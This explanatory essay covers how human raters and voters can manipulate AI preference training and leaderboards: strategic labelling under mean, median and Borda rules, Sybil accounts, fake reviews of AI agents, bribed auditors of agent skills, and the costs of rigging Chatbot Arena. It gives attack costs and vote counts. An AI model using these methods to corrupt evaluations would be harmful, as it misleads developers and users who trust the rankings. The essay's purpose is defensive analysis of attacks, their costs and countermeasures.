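
### Lying to a mean and to a median

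Suppose five raters score how harmful a chatbot's answer is, from 0 to 10. Their honest scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the mean and the median are both 4. Anya, whose honest score is 6, wants the result to be as close to 6 as possible. If the project uses the mean, she can report 10 and raise the result to 4.8. If it uses the median, reporting 10 changes nothing, because the middle score is still 4. She can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would push the result further from 6.

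The median is strategyproof here, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting what they think. A weighted median is too, as long as raters can't change their own weights through what they report. If Anya could double her weight by claiming to be certain, she would have a reason to lie again.

However, the median ignores how far apart the ratings are. If three raters give an answer 0 and two give it 10, the median is 0, as it would be if the two had given it 1. This is a problem for projects that want to know how strongly the minority objects.

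The median also stops raters from lying only if they want the result to match their own opinion. Bittensor's validators instead earn more the closer their ratings are to the median, so they do best by guessing what the others will say.

### Three options or more

Scores lie on a line, so we can tell how close each result is to Anya's 6. Three drafts of a letter have no such order, and a well-known theorem limits the rules for choosing among options like these. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite each proved it in the 1970s. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings when at least three options can win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking under such a rule, then the rule has a dictator, a person whose favourite always wins.

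With only two options the problem disappears, since a majority vote gives nobody a reason to choose the option they like less.

The five raters who ranked answers A, B and C show how raters can gain by lying. B won their Borda count with an average win rate of 70%, against 60% for A, though three of them ranked A first, B second and C third. If two of those three still rank A first but falsely rank C above B, B's average drops to 50% and A wins. Pooled reward-model training follows the Borda count, so the same lie can work there.

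An and Du suggest using rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, such as those that always elect the option that beats every other by majority, if there is one. Under such a rule, A would have won the honest vote, and B's two supporters could not have changed the result by lying. The theorem guarantees that some other set of rankings would give somebody a reason to lie, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or how easy it is to exploit. A liar needs a rough idea of how everyone else will vote. Raters who see one pair of answers at a time on a private project rarely have that, but anybody can look up the scores on a public leaderboard.

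### The price of honest labels

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to preference labels. In their model, each of *k* raters judges answers by adding up points for features, but may submit labels based on different points. They prove that two existing training methods give raters a reason to lie. One is MaxMin-RLHF, the rule that protects the worst-off group. The other aims to maximize average benefit, and in the worst case a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the benefit honest labels would have produced.

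By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method, under which no rater can ever gain by lying, must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed answers. In the worst case, it therefore delivers at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, where *k* is the number of raters.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves raters little to gain from lying:

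1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's labels, with a margin of uncertainty around it.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' points.
3. Within the remaining uncertainty, assume the least favourable values, and train the model to do as well as it can on those.

What a rater can gain by lying shrinks as they supply more labels, and four times as many labels halve it. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the loss of average benefit compared with the ideal is at most

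$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of labels from each rater, and *c* is larger when the labels reveal less about the best answers. Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. A project that doubles its raters needs four times as many labels from each of them, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term where it was.

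The guarantee also assumes that the designers can adjust every feature independently, but a real chatbot can't make its answers shorter and more detailed at the same time. Many projects also have raters who supply only a handful of labels, too few to train a reward model for each of them.

Raters may have less to gain from lying if their choices are always consistent. In the model studied in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), raters can manipulate training by changing how often they pick an answer. Someone who slightly prefers brief answers can pick them every time and appear to have a strong preference. If each rater already chooses consistently, nobody can exaggerate their preferences this way, and training approaches a rule that settles each issue by a separate vote, under which raters gain nothing by lying. Real raters are much less consistent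 and often contradict themselves.

Payments can also discourage manipulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions proposals modelled on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people state what each option is worth to them and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays an amount equal to any loss their answer causes the others. In the vote on the caretaker's phone line, a chatbot would bring each of four neighbours a gain of 1 and Maud a loss of 10. A neighbour who claimed a gain of 8 would swing the vote to the chatbot by 11 to 10, but would pay 7 for something worth 1.

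The mechanism charges honest people too. Maud keeps the phone line but owes 4, the amount the others lose by it. It seems harsh to bill a blind tenant for the only service she can use. The mechanism also fails if two neighbours each claim a gain of 9. Maud then loses the phone line, and neither neighbour pays anything because neither changes the result alone. Because payments are often impractical, Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid them.

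### Cutting the weight of inaccurate raters

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward honesty with influence instead of money. Their method runs in rounds, which might be weekly. Raters state how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the system averages their probabilities by weight. Customers then use the model, and their experience shows which answers were in fact better. At the end of the round, the system multiplies each rater's weight by

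$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{the rater's average Brier score in that round})$$

where α sets how harshly it punishes errors. Honest probabilities earn the best expected Brier score, so raters who want as much weight as possible should tell the truth.

Hao and Duan measure success by regret, which is the system's total squared error minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. Regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds *T* with equal weights or the median, but no faster than the square root of *T* with their method, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit on regret per round. For five raters and 100 rounds, their formula sets α at about 0.12, which would give a rater with an average Brier score of 0.1 about 12 times the final weight of one with 0.3.

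These results assume that the right answers arrive after every round, which rarely happens with preference labels. "Right" also means what customers turned out to prefer, so a rater who speaks for a minority of customers is given less weight without having made a mistake. Hao and Duan tested the method only in simulations, with randomly generated preferences.

This analysis also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake, whichever decisions it lets them influence. Even the median fails under this assumption, because raters who want the system to adopt their number, whatever it is, all end up reporting the same arbitrary one. The assumption also leaves out the most worrying attacker, who answers honestly for a year to gain weight and then lies about the one question that matters.

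### One person, many accounts

Anya couldn't move the median by exaggerating, but she can by opening more accounts. If she adds four accounts that each report 10, the median of the nine scores becomes 6, the score she wanted. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person gains influence by posing as many people.

Equal votes need a defence against people who open extra accounts, because each account brings another vote. The strongest defence is proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different human being. A project might ask for a passport, a phone number or a face scan. Each check keeps out some honest people, such as those without papers or those who fear their employer, and none stops an attacker from paying real people for their votes.

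Choosing the voters at random limits the damage further. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of a site's million accounts. In an open vote, those accounts can vote as often as the site allows, while most honest users don't vote. They would hold only half a seat, on average, on a random panel of 500.

Posted stakes need no identity check if weight is proportional to money, because someone who divides 10,000 pounds among 100 accounts has the same total influence as before. Under a square-root rule, splitting the money adds influence, as it does in quadratic voting. A cap on each account's stake has the same weakness. So these usual ways to stop rich people from dominating work only if the project can tell which accounts belong to the same person. If it can't, it has to either let people gain influence through fake accounts or let influence rise in proportion to money.

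A new account starts with little reputation, and money alone doesn't produce more, so weighting by reputation seems to avoid the dilemma. But people can build up a reputation honestly and then use it to manipulate results, or sell the account to somebody who will.

### Fake reviews of AI agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a review system that requires no identity, stake or track record. The system, ERC-8004, is a public register for AI agents that do business with one another, and it launched in January 2026. Agents can list themselves on it, and their customers can review them. By 13 May it had more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 reviews on three blockchains. The register blocks owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can get around this by using a new wallet.

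The researchers flagged reviewers as likely Sybils if the same source had first put money in their wallets.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score across 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

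A shared source of money suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a company might set up wallets for its customers. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The register's own summary is a plain average, which one extreme review can move by any amount. The share of false reports needed to control a result completely is called its breakdown point, which is zero for the mean and about 50% for the median. A median would have given some protection on Ethereum, where 41% of all reviews were suspect, but hardly any on the other two chains, where more than 90% were.

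Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each "principal", the person or organisation behind a set of accounts. This is person-weighting, but with the harder problem of working out which accounts belong to the same principal. Even limiting each account would help, since one reviewer on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. They also recommend tying reviews to proof that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of reviews on each chain had no proof of a payment or a completed task.

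Xiong and colleagues also want influence to cost more when more depends on it. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, but that was 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

### Reputation that people can spend

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, designed a system that weights auditors' votes by reputation. AI agents can install "skills", packages of instructions and software tools, and some are malicious. At least five auditors examine each new skill, and it passes if those who call it safe hold at least 60% of the voters' combined reputation. Auditors must also post a deposit, which keeps out throwaway accounts and pays any fines. The deposit doesn't affect voting weight, because otherwise a rich attacker could outvote auditors with better records.

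Newcomers start with 100 reputation points out of a possible 1,000, so ten of them together match one auditor with the maximum score. In the researchers' simulations, a good vote earns 15 points and a bad one loses 30. Reputation also fades by 0.5% per period, which stops auditors from relying on old successes.

In a simulation of 600 rounds, honest auditors' balances grew from 100 tokens to 189, while auditors who voted wrongly 70% of the time lost all of theirs. In another, 20% to 40% of auditors colluded to approve bad skills, and the full group's accuracy still improved over 100 rounds. The design assumes honest auditors hold most of the reputation. The researchers' best-known result, 97.6% accuracy on 1,079 real skills, doesn't test the weights, because it came from six automated checks with one vote each.

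The simulation also shows how a patient attacker could profit. Auditors who voted correctly 80% of the time finished with 148 tokens, and the rules treat an honest auditor who is wrong one time in five the same as a dishonest one who takes a bribe one time in five. Honest auditors ended with about 745 points, so one of them would lose only 4% of their reputation by casting a single corrupt vote. An attacker can build that reputation at little cost because the system pays for honest work.

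Shen and colleagues prove that honesty earns an auditor the most in a single round, but they assume that a bribe is always smaller than the fine. The fine is only twice the standard fee for one audit, and a skill that steals bank details could be worth far more to its maker. Larger penalties would help. The system already resets an auditor's reputation to zero for leaking a confidential skill, and it could do the same for approving a dangerous one. But auditors who made an honest mistake would also lose their reputation, which might leave few people willing to judge difficult cases.

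### What would it take to rig Arena?

Arena is tempting to manipulate because a high rank is worth a lot of money to a developer, anyone can vote as often as the site's limits allow, and the public ranking shows exactly how far ahead a rival is. Two teams of researchers warned Arena in 2024 and published estimates of the cost of manipulating the ranking in 2025. They used copies of about 1.7 million past votes to avoid affecting the real ranking.

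In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025), working with Arena's developers, assumed that an attacker could usually recognise the anonymous models. The attacker then needed 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to do the same for the fifth-placed model. Models with fewer votes were easier to move. Raising the last-placed model, in 129th, by four places took only 381 votes.

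These figures leave out most of the attacker's work, because any one model seldom appears in a contest. The attacker would have to go through about 45,000 contests to cast those 696 votes, and 206,000 to cast the 3,127.

Min, Pang and colleagues (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, 2025) found that an attacker could sometimes improve a model's rank by voting in only hundreds of contests. Arena fits all its scores together, so a vote on two models slightly affects the others' scores, and an attacker can promote a model without waiting for it to appear. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary votes raised a model one place, while rigged votes raised it 15.

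The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Gaining two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. The researchers also tested attacks that involve choosing the questions or entering extra models. Each type of attack could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and all of them together could raise some by up to 45. A filter for false votes would miss some of this manipulation, since a model's supporters can vote honestly on questions they chose to suit it.

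Two per cent of the votes on Arena's text ranking in November 2026 would be about 185,000. That figure makes a new model look safer from manipulation than it is, because a new model has far fewer votes of its own.

The top of a ranking can be fragile even if nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can change which models rank highest. Arena sensibly treats models with overlapping ranges as tied. A first place that depends on such a small share of votes gives users almost no information, so it shouldn't be worth rigging.

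### Arena's defences

Huang and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

*N* is the number of contests or votes, *m* is how many of them the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the prices of an account, of each action, and of the preparations. If the site had no defences, one free account would be enough, and the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparations.

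Logins raise the price of an account, and limits on use force an attacker to buy more accounts. At 100 contests per account, moving from second place to first would take 450 accounts. Puzzles meant to stop bots raise the price of each action. Ignoring repeated prompts could add much more, about $2.20 per contest, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 contests needed. This last defence works less well against a company promoting its own model, because the company may be able to recognise the model's answers whatever the prompt.

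Arena already had bot protection, usage limits and checks for malicious users when the study began, and it was adding logins and more puzzles when the study came out. At the time, Arena knew of no real attempts to rig the ranking. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence can stop an attacker who can afford to hire real people.

They also tested a way to spot attackers by comparing each user's votes with those that past votes would predict, and flagging any pattern that an honest user would produce less than 1% of the time. The test catches careless attackers but can miss those who otherwise vote like everybody else. It also wrongly flags about one honest user in a hundred. Those users are unlikely to be a random selection, since someone who writes in a rare language may have good reason to prefer models that most users dislike.

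Arena's filter for anomalous voters, in place since September 2025, is meant to catch arbitrary votes but may also catch some rigged ones. On 13 January 2026, Arena finished overhauling how it processes votes. It now applies its filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and removes duplicate votes from its text-to-image and video rankings. The rankings barely changed, which suggests that the votes it had missed were few or evenly spread.

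Adding honest votes is also a defence, because they dilute the false ones. Since May 2026 Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into contests between two random models. These votes introduced biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena corrects for both when it fits the scores.

A ranking of AI agents that Arena launched in June 2026 relies less on votes and also uses behaviour, such as whether people download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. An attacker would have to act out whole sessions instead of clicking a button, which takes more effort, though a program could do it.

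### Betting on the ranking

A developer that rigs votes risks its reputation if anyone finds out, but prediction markets give people with no reputation to lose a motive to rig them too. According to DeFi Rate, a site about betting markets, the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket both offer contracts that pay out based on Arena's text ranking. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* gives the terms of one from 2025, which had 531 traders and a volume of $447,000. It would pay out if Mistral had the highest score at noon on the last day of the year, with ties going to the company that came first in the alphabet. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists a set of contracts for 2026 with a volume of $95,000.

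In an ordinary market, a trader profits by predicting an event better than others do. Here a trader can also profit by changing the event. If someone buys *n* contracts at the price *p*, each paying $1, and can raise the chance of winning from *p* to *q* at a cost of *c*, the scheme pays on average when

$$n(q - p) > c$$

On 3 January 2025, according to Mousterou (2025), Polymarket gave ChatGPT a 13% chance of leading the ranking at the end of the month. Ten thousand contracts at that price would have cost $1,300. If rigged votes could have raised the chance to 50%, the expected gain would have been $3,700, several times the $440 an attack would cost on an undefended site. If a defence raised that cost to $99,000, the attacker would need about 268,000 contracts to break even, and buying that many would drive up the price.

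Such bets give people a financial reason to cast votes that don't reflect any opinion of the models, and a system of equal votes counts these as much as sincere ones. The contract depends on the score at a fixed moment, so the distortion only has to last until then. Arena can remove the false votes a week later and correct its ranking, but the exchange may already have paid out.

In early 2025 someone claimed online to have made thousands of dollars by rigging Arena votes and betting on the result. The betting market existed, but the claim remains unproved. The site disputed it and said its defences filter out such votes.

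Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* argues that the danger grows when many contracts depend on one site, because attackers can keep accounts ready and spread their cost over several bets. Castle sells bot protection, so it benefits from this fear, but its reasoning follows from the cost formula. Exchanges could make manipulation less profitable by settling on a model's average score over several weeks, or by splitting the payout when Arena shows a tie.

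### Attacks, costs and defences

For questions about what to do, equal votes from randomly chosen people with verified identities are probably the hardest to manipulate, because an attacker can't volunteer for the panel or gain votes by creating extra accounts. For questions of fact, a track record is harder to fake than confidence and harder to buy than a stake, as long as someone keeps checking the answers.

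| Basis for weight | Main attack | What it costs the attacker | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | Fake accounts | Almost nothing without identity checks; with them, the price of a false identity or a bribe for each vote | Proof of personhood, or a random sample |
| Equal weight per label | Voting many times | Mostly time; in one simulation, 45,000 contests to take first place on Arena | Limits per account, filters for odd voting, or equal weight per person |
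| Track record | Earning trust, then lying when it matters | Months of honest work, which may pay for itself | Heavier penalties when more is at stake, reputation that fades, and a limit on anyone's weight |
| Confidence | Claiming to be certain | Nothing, unless somebody checks the answers | Scoring rules and test questions with known answers |
| Affected stake | Exaggerating the harm | Nothing, unless claims need evidence | Evidence of how the decision affects people, or equal budgets of votes |
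| Posted stake | Buying influence | Enough money to outweigh everybody else, though the attacker may get some of it back | Losses for wrong answers, and caps that apply to people instead of accounts |
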